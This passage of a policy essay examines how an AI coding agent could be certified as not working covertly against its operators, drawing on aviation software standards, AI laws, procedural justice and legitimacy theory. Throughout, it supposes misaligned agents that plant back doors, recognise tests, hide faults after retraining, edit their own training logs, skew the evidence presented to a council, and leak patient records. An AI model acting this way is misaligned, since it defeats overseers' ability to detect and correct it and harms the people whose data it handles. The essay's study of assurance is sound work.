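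According to Rushby, essentially all failures of flight software come from flawed requirements and none from programming errors. The process therefore seems very good at making software meet its requirements, but much less good at making the requirements right. Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, finds that DO-178C assumes correct software will be safe if safety engineers have set the right requirements elsewhere.

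The coding agent has almost the opposite problem. Its requirement, not to work covertly against its operators, is clear enough. But developers cannot copy the part of aviation's method that works best, because they have no process that reliably makes a model meet that requirement.

The standard may also deserve less credit for the safety record than it gets. Rushby thinks its rules are sound and that people apply them conscientiously, but he also mentions the safety culture of a few experienced companies, Boeing's and Airbus's close oversight of their suppliers, and the industry's general caution. Daniels worries that pilots have been making up for automation failures. When a faulty sensor unit upset a Boeing 777 off Western Australia, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

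Nobody has published the data needed to separate these causes. Daniels knows of no public figures for the defects that remain at each level, and cites an analysis by Andy German that found no significant difference between levels A and B. The two levels share all but one of their objectives, so this finding is weaker evidence against the standard than it looks.

Daniels proposes a better test, in which one team would check a piece of existing open-source software to level D while another checked it to level C, then B, then A. Researchers would then compare the defects found with the effort spent. Level D has fewer than half as many objectives as level A, so if the second team found hardly any more defects than the first, much of the process would look like wasted work.

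Holloway has examined the purpose of the 71 objectives at level A in DO-178C. He judges that 21 probably bear directly on whether the software is correct, 36 mainly increase confidence that it is, and 14 set the context. One of the 36, for example, is that the tests run every statement in the program. A program can be correct even if its tests miss a statement, but engineers have less reason to believe that it is.

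The record is good evidence that aviation's whole arrangement works, but poor evidence that the written standard works by itself. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the standard, because they may copy the paperwork without whatever made it effective. In his slides *Explaining Software Certification*, Rushby recommends finding out how certification works before extending it to other areas, such as cars and security.

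### Which of aviation's advantages AI developers share

Rushby's *Scientific Certification* observes that standards of this kind work well in stable fields. Passenger aircraft are all fundamentally similar, and new generations arrive ten or twenty years apart, which gives committees time to agree on good practice. The committee that wrote DO-178C took about seven years. A committee that spent seven years on a standard for language models and finished in 2026 would have started in 2019, when the best models had trouble keeping a page of text coherent.

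Changes to language models can also suddenly make a standard less effective. For example, a standard might reasonably have required developers to monitor their models' written reasoning. When OpenAI changed the architecture between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, that reasoning became much less informative. OpenAI could have continued to meet the standard while learning much less from the monitoring.

When a company modifies approved aircraft software, the FAA tells it to analyse what the change affects and what it must verify again. An engineer who corrects the fuel display can often show that the change doesn't affect the autopilot. But further training can change all of a coding agent's weights at once, so its developer cannot identify a part that the update didn't change.

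Engineers also can't trace a requirement to the weights. If the agent must never disable a log, they can't identify which weights prevent it from doing so. The developer could apply DO-178C to the ordinary program that runs the model and show that it multiplies the weights correctly, but it would do so even if the model were a saboteur.

AI developers have a better chance of copying the way aviation learns from failures. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for causes, and the FAA orders repairs or, as with the 737 MAX, grounds the fleet. Before a company reuses old software, it has to correct known faults and any related deficiencies in the process that produced them. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves safety in the long run, even if the fleet keeps flying and some repairs are imperfect.

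METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack somewhat resembles an air accident report. But investigators always notice a crash, and they may still not have found a back door that the coding agent planted last spring. A repair to an agent is also harder to trust than one to aircraft software, because retraining the agent after a failed check may teach it to conceal its faults from inspectors.

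### What current AI instruments check

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, is the nearest thing to a general process certificate for AI. It covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, decide how to deal with them, audit itself, and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor reads the documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records.

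None of this requires any particular evidence about alignment. The coding agent's developer could list "the agent may plant back doors" as a risk, commit to having an engineer review its code each week, and show the auditor a year of signed reviews. The auditor could correctly conclude that the developer carries out the reviews it promised, but would be relying largely on the developer's own judgment that weekly reviews catch back doors.

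Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belong to this category. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign it write a safety framework and a report on each model, and must consider loss of control as one of four specified risks. The code also calls for them to consider whether a model tends to deceive people or act against their intentions.

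The code therefore addresses alignment directly. But when Seth and Sankarapu classified the evidence that AI laws and guidelines accept, they found that Article 55 accepts behavioural tests and documents. A well-hidden objective may not show up in either.

The Act also requires that human overseers of high-risk systems be able to "correctly interpret" the systems' output, but it doesn't say how correct the interpretation has to be or how to check it. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a developer could technically comply by supplying a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that supposedly influenced the output most. A loan officer could look at such a map every day and still misunderstand why the system rejects applicants.

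California's SB 53 leaves even more to developers. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a summary of their assessments when they release a new model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that lawmakers don't yet know which practices work and companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. One purpose of this approach is to produce evidence for better laws later.

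By this reasoning, SB 53 isn't really a process standard in the aviation sense, since it does not claim to know a good process. Seth and Sankarapu also place it among the instruments that accept behavioural tests and documents, although the absence of catastrophic risk is hard to establish from either. (How much access an outsider would need to check such claims is a separate problem.)

Part of SB 53 does bear on alignment. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. These include cases in which a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. One such report would be strong evidence against the coding agent, but a year without any would be only weak evidence in its favour, because developers can report only the deceptions they discover.

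Levy and Perl instead object that no major framework defines how much risk is acceptable or how to verify that a system stays within the limit. They propose that an authority set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it covers. A statistical tool called RoMA would then estimate the system's failure rate by altering inputs at random and measuring how close the system comes to a wrong answer. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, RoMA's estimates came within 1% of the exact figures and took under 16 minutes.

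The RoMA paper presents aviation as its model, but aviation does not verify software by measuring its failure rate. The limit of one failure in a billion hours applies to a function of the aircraft, and the software's developers meet objectives instead because they cannot measure such a rate. RoMA also treats failures as random. A customer might use it to estimate how often the coding agent would misread a command containing a typo, but not how often the agent would betray its operators after waiting for a good opportunity.

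### Courts that review procedure

Judges face the same problem as certifiers when they review expert agencies' decisions. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency lowered the annual limit for fine soot in the air from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. A judge has no good way to tell whether 9 is the right number, but can check whether the agency published its proposal, considered the objections, and gave reasons that its evidence could support.

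Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that American administrative law has increasingly substituted procedure for substance as government has grown more technical. When courts do look at substance, they often ask whether a decision was plausible rather than correct. Justice John Paul Stevens acknowledged the difficulty during deliberations over a technical emissions case, saying, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

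Under these procedures, changing the soot limit took three years and drew 700,000 public comments, and the agency explained the new number in a preamble of about 200 pages. Caputo argues that each added procedure made individual decisions easier to review, but that together they made government harder to understand. An AI standard could develop the same problem if every incident added another document for developers to complete, until nobody outside the company could tell which documents mattered.

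A court that upholds the soot limit finds that the agency set it lawfully, not that 9 is the right number. Lawfulness matters partly because a proper procedure can give an agency the authority to decide. A process certificate for the coding agent should likewise state that the developer followed the standard, without adding that the agent is aligned.

Caputo thinks that AI might eventually reverse some of this substitution. If agencies use AI systems to make decisions, advances in alignment, interpretability and the supervision of AI could allow kinds of verification that are impossible with human officials. He calls this more speculative than the rest of his proposal. A reviewer can have a model decide the same benefits claim repeatedly with only the applicant's nationality changed, which wouldn't work with an official because they would remember the earlier decision.

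For the coding agent, this hope is partly circular. The verification would depend on methods for finding out what a model is disposed to do, and the certifier is assessing the process because those methods are not good enough. A model could also recognise the ten thousand repeated claims as a test.

Technical progress can still let certifiers replace evidence about the process with evidence about the system, one claim at a time. Once an engineer has proved that the gate in front of the live servers never forwards an unapproved command, the certifier no longer needs to ask how carefully the developer wrote the gate. Rushby thinks aircraft certifiers may need to make a similar shift, examining the software itself more and the process less, as companies outsource more of their software to firms without a long safety tradition.

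### When everyone complies

A process standard can lose its value as evidence because people start to rely on it. Suppose careful developers build 100 agents, of which 2 are misaligned, and careless developers build another 100, of which 18 are misaligned. While the standard is voluntary, careful developers follow it for 90 of their agents and careless developers follow it for 10 of theirs. If following it has no effect on the agents, about 3.6% of the compliant agents are misaligned, compared with 10% of all agents, so a customer could reasonably prefer an agent with the certificate.

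Now suppose that big customers demand the certificate, and every developer gets one. Of the 200 certified agents, 20 (10%) are misaligned. No agent has become worse, but the certificate no longer helps customers tell which agents to trust. It used to identify careful developers, and now careless ones have it too. The certificate doesn't lose its value this way if the required practices themselves improve the agents, which is why the premise that some practices reliably produce aligned agents is so important.

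Careless developers may also follow the practices in a way that defeats their purpose. If the standard requires 10,000 adversarial tests, a developer can run 10,000 easy ones. Rushby thinks experienced aircraft companies embrace their standard instead of merely following its letter, but that attitude is hard to write into a standard.

### Fixing the wrong practices

A standard written before anyone knows what works can make a bad practice compulsory. A committee might reasonably require developers to penalise a model whenever it writes down a harmful plan, but this can teach the model to hide such plans. A developer who understood this danger would then have to choose between making the model safer and getting it certified.

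Aviation shows that even a good rule can be hard to revise. At level A, tests must meet a criterion called MC/DC. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the left wheels and the right wheels are both on the ground. MC/DC requires tests showing that each of these conditions can change the result by itself. Besides serving its obvious purpose of thorough testing, MC/DC forces engineers to write very detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement calls for, because they have to derive the tests from the requirements and measure their coverage on the code.

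DO-178B did not spell out these purposes. A company with a cleverer method of testing could therefore replace MC/DC, satisfy the obvious purpose, and lose the other two without anyone noticing. Daniels fears that cost-cutting could cause the same kind of loss, because an industry that doesn't know why its standard works might drop something essential. Rushby proposes stating the purpose of each objective and the argument that connects the objectives to safety. A standard for AI developers would need this more than aviation does, since engineers will have to replace its practices much sooner.

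### The same process, a different agent

Even a developer who follows a good standard can produce a misaligned agent. Suppose a careful process still gives one agent in 50 a hidden objective, perhaps because of the random order in which the models see their training examples. The certifier would see the same policies, signed reviews and approved methods for all 50 agents, so process evidence alone could not get the probability of misalignment below 2% for any of them. That is twenty times the 0.1% that the certifier could accept in the earlier example.

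The 737 MAX crashes and the A320 crash at Warsaw are the nearest parallels in aviation, since in both cases the software met its specification and still did the wrong thing. But engineers could read those specifications afterwards and see the mistake. A training process can reward only honest work, contain nothing anyone would call a mistake, and still produce an agent that works honestly only when it expects someone to check.

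The certifier therefore has to examine the agent as well as the process. In aviation, a feasible amount of testing provides more assurance when the certifier has confidence in the process. The same could be true for the coding agent if researchers established that some training process usually works, but the tests would still have to be ones the agent doesn't recognise.

### Tracing a failure afterwards

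Defenders of process standards can reply that records are worth keeping even if they cannot show that an agent is aligned. Suppose a customer finds a back door eight months after the coding agent went on sale. If the developer kept the training examples, the rewards and the checkpoints, investigators can look for when the agent began to plant back doors. They may trace the behavior to a batch of examples bought from one supplier. The developer can then check every other model that learned from that batch, and the certifier can suspend those models' certificates in the meantime.

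Without those records, the developer might retrain the agent on the same examples and reproduce the same habit. The records also make it harder for a company to claim precautions it never took. And if enough developers share what they find, a future committee could learn which practices tend to come before failures, much as aviation's standard-setters have learned from accident reports.

This reply seems right, but it supports keeping records more than granting certificates. The first customers are still harmed, and some of the harm may be irreversible. Investigators can't trace a back door until somebody notices it, and even then they may find nothing, because the cause of a behavior can be spread across millions of training examples that all look harmless.

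Developers also need to protect the records from their own agents, which they increasingly use to write training code and monitor other models. If an agent can edit the logs of its own training, the certifier cannot rely on those logs to find out what went wrong, so the developer would have to keep a copy that no agent can change.

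## Legitimacy as a standard

Tests and inspections give the certifier at best an estimate, such as a 0.02% probability that the coding agent has a hidden objective. Somebody must still decide whether that is low enough. Suppose a hospital wants to let the agent work on the servers that hold 40,000 patients' records. Examining the agent can help establish whether it is aligned, but not who may accept the remaining risk on the patients' behalf or whose values should determine how bad a leak would be.

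Some writers want AI systems to meet a standard of legitimacy as well as safety. Under a legitimacy standard, a hospital, for example, could use an AI agent only if a body with the right to make that decision had approved it.

### Having the right and seeming to have it

A body is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make decisions that bind or endanger other people, and in the sociological sense if those people believe it has that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the sociological sense to Max Weber, who thought people accept authority because it is traditional, because they have faith in a leader, or because they trust the legality of the system.

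A health authority that secretly takes bribes from developers can be legitimate in the sociological sense, meaning that the public accepts its authority, until the bribes become public. An honest authority can lose that acceptance because of a false rumour and still have the right to decide.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense and distinguishes it from alignment. He argues that social media platforms let far more people publish and find an audience, yet the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. Similarly, he argues, a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy.

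Acceptance can matter even to someone who cares only about safety. Nurses and technicians who think the hospital had no right to install the agent may refuse to use it or work around its safeguards. But acceptance can be easy to obtain. Abiri cites a survey in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, in which respondents considered policies more legitimate if the policies followed legal forms, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights. This was true even of censorship of online speech. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect. A certifier could likewise win acceptance with numbered clauses and a public register, without learning anything more about the agent. Abiri also warns of this, and calls it "legitimacy-washing".

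### A cake, a trial and a bet

If a body has the right to decide, following its procedure may be enough to make some of its decisions right, but not others. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) distinguishes three kinds of procedure. The book is about justice, but elsewhere Rawls writes about legitimacy in the normative sense and treats it as a weaker requirement, so a law can be legitimate and still be unjust.

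Perfect procedural justice requires an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to produce it. Suppose several people want to divide a cake, and equal shares are fair. One of them cuts the cake and takes the last piece. If the cutter can cut accurately and wants as much cake as possible, the pieces will be equal. The others don't need to know whether the cutter is generous, which is the kind of knowledge a certifier lacks about an AI system.

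A criminal trial illustrates imperfect procedural justice. Again there is an independent standard, since the court should convict the defendant only if they committed the crime. But no rules of evidence guarantee the correct verdict. The court can convict an innocent person even when everyone in the courtroom does their job properly.

Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for judging the outcome. If several people make a series of fair bets, any distribution of their money at the end is fair, or at least not unfair. Rawls assumes that the bets favour nobody on average, that everybody bets voluntarily and that nobody cheats. He adds that people must actually have made the bets. Almost any distribution of money could have resulted from fair gambling, so without this condition a thief could justify keeping a stolen wallet by arguing that its owner might have lost the money at cards.

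The certificate's factual claim resembles the verdict in a trial. Whether the agent is disposed to work covertly against its operators does not depend on what the certifier decides, and no available procedure always finds the answer. A procedure that was both sound and complete would always find it, just as having the person who cuts a cake take the last slice ensures equal shares.

The comparison with a trial is imperfect because courts would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one, while the certifier would rather turn away a good agent than certify a bad one. A trial is also about a past event, so a confession or a new witness may one day settle what happened.

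Other parts of the certificate are closer to the bet. When a wrongful pass was 1,000 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal, an agent with a 0.022% probability of misalignment qualified for the certificate. If patients consider a leak of their records 10,000 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal, the limit is about 0.01% and the same agent fails. The certifier cannot find out which ratio to use by testing the agent. Within some range, a ratio may be acceptable because the right people chose it fairly.

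That range has limits, as Rawls's own version does. A committee would be wrong to judge the publication of 40,000 medical records no worse than one lost sale, even if it voted fairly. Unlike Rawls's gamblers, the patients also never agreed to take the risk.

### Estlund's coin

Certification needs more than a fair procedure, because a fair procedure can fail to distinguish aligned agents from misaligned ones. A certifier that flipped a coin for each agent would give every developer the same chance and no reason to offer a bribe. But if 1,000 of 10,000 agents were misaligned, it would pass about 500 misaligned agents and 4,500 aligned ones, so misalignment would be as common among certified agents as among the rest.

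In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) raises this problem for democracy by asking why people should obey a law they voted against. He uses legitimacy in the normative sense. The fairness of voting is not a sufficient answer, because a coin flip between two proposals is also fair, and hardly anyone would feel bound by a tax law chosen that way. A coin flip treats everyone equally, since nobody can influence the outcome, and it would save the cost of campaigns and debates.

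Requiring a discussion first does not solve the problem. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund imagines citizens who debate a question thoroughly and then choose at random among the options that anyone still supports. This is as fair as a vote, but it makes no use of what they learned from the debate. He concludes that a legitimate procedure must be fair and must also tend to produce better decisions than chance, in a way that all reasonable citizens could accept.

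He does not conclude that experts should rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, which medical knowledge does not replace. Similarly, a certifier may know more about hidden objectives than anyone at the hospital. That gives patients a reason to listen, but it does not entitle the certifier to put their records at risk.

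Estlund's model is a jury. If a jury convicts someone after a proper trial, a jailer who privately thinks the prisoner is innocent still should not open the cell. The verdict binds him partly because juries tend to be right, but a wrong verdict can still bind him.

Such a verdict gives people a reason to comply, which Estlund separates from a reason to believe the verdict is right. He accepts that someone with better information may learn little about the right answer from a democratic decision. If an elected health authority approves the coding agent, a technician at the hospital may have a duty not to sabotage the installation but can still have good reason to think the agent is misaligned. The distinction matters for a certificate because people read it as information about the agent, not only as permission to use it.

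Estlund's view also makes a legitimacy standard depend on evidence. Suppose misaligned agents recognise every test and pass as often as aligned ones. A certification body that votes on the test results would then be no better at telling the two apart than one that flips a coin. On his account, it would have little authority to approve agents on that basis, even if it held public hearings and counted the votes honestly.

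Other philosophers deny that authority requires a tendency to be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Christiano argues that only democracy publicly treats people as equals, and Daniel Viehoff and Niko Kolodny argue that it prevents some citizens from being subordinate to others. A coin flip does neither in the way a vote does. These replies are fairly persuasive for a decision about how serious a leak of medical records is, because treating people as equals there means counting their concerns equally. They do not help determine whether the agent has a hidden objective, because giving each patient an equal vote on that would respect the patients but reveal nothing about the agent.

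### Who accepts the remaining risk

The best argument for a legitimacy standard is based on what the patients are owed. However good the evidence, the agent might still copy or publish their records. The hospital saves money and the developer makes a sale, but the patients bear much of the risk, and many have no other hospital nearby. People who impose a serious risk on others for their own benefit owe those others a justification they could accept. Most patients cannot assess probes and test transcripts themselves, so the justification has to come from a procedure they could accept. On this argument, the hospital and developer may impose the risk only through such a procedure.

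If "could accept" means actual consent, the hospital would have to ask all 40,000 patients. If 1% refused, it would have to keep 400 people's records away from the agent. It should probably do so if that is easy, but a back door in a shared network may expose everyone's records, including theirs, and then a single refusal would stop the project. Continuing to come to the hospital is a poor sign of consent when the next one is 200 kilometres away, although John Locke made a similar argument about citizens who stay in a country.

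A weaker requirement is hypothetical consent, meaning that people would agree under ideal conditions, for example if they were well informed and reasonable. The philosopher John Simmons objects that such consent shows only that an arrangement is good and doesn't give anyone the right to impose it. For example, a man who would gladly have lent his neighbour his car still has a complaint if the neighbour takes it without asking.

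Estlund proposes a third possibility, which he calls normative consent. He argues that if it would be morally wrong for someone to refuse an authority, refusing does not free them from it. For example, it would be wrong to refuse the authority of a decent jury system, so juries have authority over people who never agreed to it. He does not extend this argument from authority to invasive acts. Even if a patient is wrong to refuse a life-saving operation, the surgeon is not permitted to operate.

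Exposing someone's medical records to a small risk seems to lie between making a rule and performing an operation. Normative consent could therefore support a public authority that limits the risk for all hospitals, but it gives less support to a single hospital that wants to expose a patient's records to that risk after the patient has said no.

The claim that somebody with the right to do so must set the general limits on risk does not imply that every risk needs its own vote. Requiring consent to each risk would forbid most of ordinary life, since drivers put pedestrians at risk every day, and airlines fly over houses, without asking the people below. But legislatures make the rules for driving and flying, people can campaign to change them, and victims can claim compensation.

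In Estlund's view, people who are vicious or entirely unreasonable cannot veto a justification that everyone else could accept. But an objection can count even if it is mistaken. A certifier can ignore a rival developer that objects only to protect its own sales, but it has to answer a patient who fears that their HIV diagnosis will be exposed, even if the patient overestimates how likely that is.

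The argument is much weaker for the certificate as first drafted, which covered a company's own test servers. If only the company could suffer serious losses, it can accept the risk in an ordinary contract. The question of legitimacy becomes harder when the agent moves to live systems that hold other people's data.

### Principles that people could accept

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel applies the idea of hypothetical agreement to the values an AI system should follow. He uses legitimacy in its normative sense, looking for principles that can be justified to people who disagree. He argues that the task is to find fair principles for AI rather than to discover which moral theory is true. One route is to look for principles that people with different outlooks already share, but he thinks it may be too early to speak of such a consensus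 on AI.

Another route is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. They might turn out to be the coding agent's developer, a hospital manager or a patient whose records are on the server. They would surely forbid secret back doors, since the ban would barely burden an honest developer and would protect everybody else. They would find it harder to agree on how much evidence to demand, because more evidence protects patients but delays software that could also help them.

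Gabriel expects people behind the veil of ignorance to choose different principles for different kinds of AI, with some principles common to all. A personal assistant, for example, would need different rules from a program that allocates hospital beds. A general certificate of alignment would therefore have to cover several standards, while a certificate for one use would have to cover only one.

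*A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) proposes aligning AI systems with whatever principles a fair process produces. Two common alternatives are to align them with human intentions or to require them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The paper argues that both give too little guidance to a system that many people use in many settings, and that both rest on the wrong kind of justification.

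This would partly merge the two questions that the hospital example separated. A coding agent that faithfully did what its developer intended would count as misaligned if the developer had ignored the patients when choosing its principles. That may be a good reason to criticise the developer. But a certifier who used "misaligned" for both an agent with a secret plan and an honest agent with badly chosen rules could confuse customers, who would need to respond to the two very differently.

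Seth Lazar, another philosopher, calls search engines and similar systems "automatic authorities" because they already largely determine what people may know, what they may have and what their options will be, as Abiri reports. Lazar holds that those who build and run these systems owe the public an explanation good enough for reasonable people to determine whether they are governed legitimately. This is legitimacy in the normative sense, since people could be wrong about whether they have it.

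A coding agent has little of this power when it repairs software. It would have more if it rewrote the program that ranks patients on a waiting list. A patient who dropped from tenth to fortieth place could then reasonably ask why, and which person or body was responsible. Caputo similarly distinguishes, for government agencies, between understanding the reasons for a decision and being able to identify who made it.

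Abiri thinks that a public explanation need not cover every output. The operator could publish what a system tries to do and what it will not do, then send a short letter explaining its reasons when a decision seriously affects someone. But nobody can verify what the system tries to do. If the coding agent has a hidden objective, the hospital will have published a false explanation in good faith, and patients would judge the legitimacy of the arrangement on wrong information.

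Abiri's own proposals concern institutions more than models. He calls his three principles integration, familiarity and contestation. Under integration, a body that people already recognise as entitled to make rules, such as a legislature or a regulator, sets the standard. For the hospital, this could mean that the health regulator, rather than the developer, decides how much risk is acceptable. Familiarity requires rules and reasons that ordinary people can find and follow. Contestation lets people have a decision reviewed within short, published deadlines by reviewers who have a right to the records they need.

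Appeals could improve the evidence as well as public acceptance if a technician who had seen an AI agent change a log could force the certifier to investigate. Abiri warns that appeals can also be just for show. He cites Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. The board can improve how Meta makes these decisions, but it cannot justify Meta's power to make them.

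### Letting the public write the rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested whether members of the public could write a model's principles. Anthropic trains its models partly by having a model judge answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. Before this test, Anthropic's employees had chosen the list.

The researchers recruited about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis groups people who tend to vote alike, so the researchers could look for statements with support in every group. The researchers left out a statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another that put individual liberty ahead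 of collective welfare, because the groups disagreed about both.

About half of the ideas in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, for example for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one model on each list. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test of nine kinds of social stereotype.

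The experiment shows that public input can change how a model behaves without an obvious loss of ability. It is weaker evidence about legitimacy. The participants were all Americans, though people elsewhere use the same models. Anthropic's researchers merged similar statements and reworded them for training, and the company had no duty to adopt the resulting list. Abiri would want an institution with recognised authority to adopt the list and explain any departure from it. His approach, which he calls "public constitutional AI", remains a proposal.

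The researchers also did not test whether either model had a hidden objective. Training on a list of principles can leave such an objective in place, no matter who wrote the list.

### Four hospitals

In the simplest case, the agent is aligned and the decision to use it is legitimate. The regulator set the risk limit after a public consultation, the hospital answered the patients' objections, and the agent has no hidden objective, so nobody has a complaint. But on the day of the approval, nobody could have distinguished this hospital from one that approved a misaligned agent after the same consultation and test results.

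At a second hospital, the agent is aligned, but a manager installs it without telling anyone. The records stay safe and the patients lose nothing, but they have the same complaint as the man whose neighbour took his car and brought it back undamaged. The manager also has no way of knowing that the agent is aligned, so the good result is partly luck.

Legitimacy matters when a body refuses to approve an AI system, as well as when it imposes a risk by approving one. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staff member, describes how the United States government restricted new AI models in mid-2026. In his account, an officially voluntary testing programme worked as a licensing system, and even the administration did not know what a developer had to do to get approval. The public lost access to Anthropic's Fable, and OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 to only a few companies.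 This is one critic's account, with a disclaimer that it is not OpenAI's view, and he agrees that the security concerns were serious. If his account is right, the government may have had good reason to hold back a model and still have done so illegitimately, because a developer cannot meet or challenge requirements that nobody has stated.

At a third hospital, an elected council heard the evidence in public and voted to accept the risk of using an agent that is in fact misaligned. Eight months later, the agent copies the records to an outside server. If Estlund's comparison with juries is right, the officials who carried out the council's decision acted properly, and an engineer who had secretly disabled the agent on a hunch would have overstepped. The council's approval may also affect who should pay compensation, but it does not help recover the records.

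Such an approval cannot bind people indefinitely. Courts reopen convictions when new evidence appears, and Estlund accepts limits to the authority of mistaken decisions. Once the engineer finds the back door, the council's vote is no longer a reason to leave the agent running.

The fourth hospital's council approves the agent based on evidence that the agent itself shaped by summarising its own logs and drafting the answers to members' questions. The agent could have skewed that evidence without lying, for example by describing thousands of successful repairs in detail and putting one unexplained connection to an outside server in an appendix.

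A large council offers no protection against a misleading summary. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. With 101 members who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a misleading summary reduces each member's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and a larger council would do even worse. Estlund doubts that the theorem applies to real democracies. Here, the members' judgements are also not independent, because they all read the same summary.

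This approval could be fully legitimate in the sociological sense, as long as nobody learned who wrote the summary. It is not legitimate in the normative sense, because no reasonable patient would accept a review in which the agent being judged selected the evidence. This is true even if the agent is aligned and the summary is accurate, since the council had no way to check. The council could ask people with no stake in the sale to prepare the evidence from logs that the agent could not edit. Slower influence would be harder to correct for. If the council members had taken advice from the developer's models for years, those models might have helped shape the values the members used to judge the risk.

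### What approval can and cannot support

Approval cannot make an unsafe system safe, as in the case of the third hospital, and this is the central objection to a legitimacy standard. But besides its factual claim, a certificate also grants permission to use the system. Similarly, a surgeon needs a patient's signed consent to have the right to operate, even though the signature does not make the operation succeed.

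A legitimate body can choose the values behind the certificate. It can decide that covert action matters more than an occasional open refusal, or that leaking medical records is 10,000 times as harmful as turning away a good agent. Engineers can explain the consequences of each choice, but their expertise does not entitle them to choose for everyone else.

Such a body can also accept a stated risk for a stated use. If it accepts a 0.02% probability of misalignment for Agent 3.1 on the records server, that acceptance does not cover version 3.2 or the intensive care ward's equipment. Caputo suggests a similar rule for government agencies, under which a sufficiently important change to an AI model would require a new procedure. The acceptance also depends on the estimate being right. If the certifier wrongly counted four overlapping checks as independent and the true probability was 2%, the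 council imposed a risk a hundred times larger than the one it accepted.

The factual claim that the agent will not work covertly against its operators needs evidence about the agent, which an open procedure can help to find. If a technician mentions at a public hearing that the agent once switched off a log, the certifier should raise the probability of misalignment. The technician's report justifies that change. Once the certifier has taken it into account, the openness of the hearing and the fairness of the vote provide no further evidence. If the council met again the next day and unanimously reaffirmed its approval, the probability of misalignment would stay the same.

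## Who certifies, with what access and at whose expense

When a hospital's council accepts a 0.02% risk from the coding agent, it relies on whoever produced that figure. If the developer chose and paid the assessor, decided which records to show and edited the report, the council is accepting a risk that nobody has properly estimated.

A verdict on the agent is most useful when the assessor meets four conditions. The assessor must be able to report bad news without suffering for it (independence), see the evidence relevant to the claim (access), see it early enough to affect what the developer does (timing), and tell the public what it found (power to publish). An assessor can meet three of these conditions and still be of little use to the council.

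### Who pays the assessor

In the earlier example, 95% of aligned agents and 20% of misaligned agents passed a check, and a pass lowered the probability of misalignment from 10% to 2.3%. Suppose the assessor depends on the developer for repeat business, and therefore passes half of the agents it should fail. Then 97.5% of aligned agents and 60% of misaligned ones pass, and a pass lowers the probability only to 6.4%. Customers who don't know about the leniency will still think it is 2.3%.

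Something like this happened with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Agencies such as Moody's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and triple-A is the top grade. Investors paid for the grades until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. In the 2000s, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and needed a triple-A grade to sell them widely, because many investors could buy only highly rated bonds. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best grade.

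The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006.

Another cause was that the agencies' models gave little weight to the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, a mistake similar to treating overlapping checks as independent. An agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake. But because banks paid for the ratings, an agency that corrected its model would have lost business to those that had not, which made the mistake harder to fix. Official rules that relied on ratings also forced banks to buy them whether or not anyone believed them. A law that made AI certificates compulsory without providing for checks on the certifiers could create the same kind of demand.

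AI developers have also begun to pay for outside assessment. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor that works inside a developer with close to an employee's access. Anthropic will fund the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture.

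This seems to break a condition that more than 100 researchers and others endorsed in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, to refuse any payment that depends on their findings, and to have funding they can count on after an unflattering report. Accenture may be strict, but customers will have trouble telling whether the joint business influenced a favourable report.

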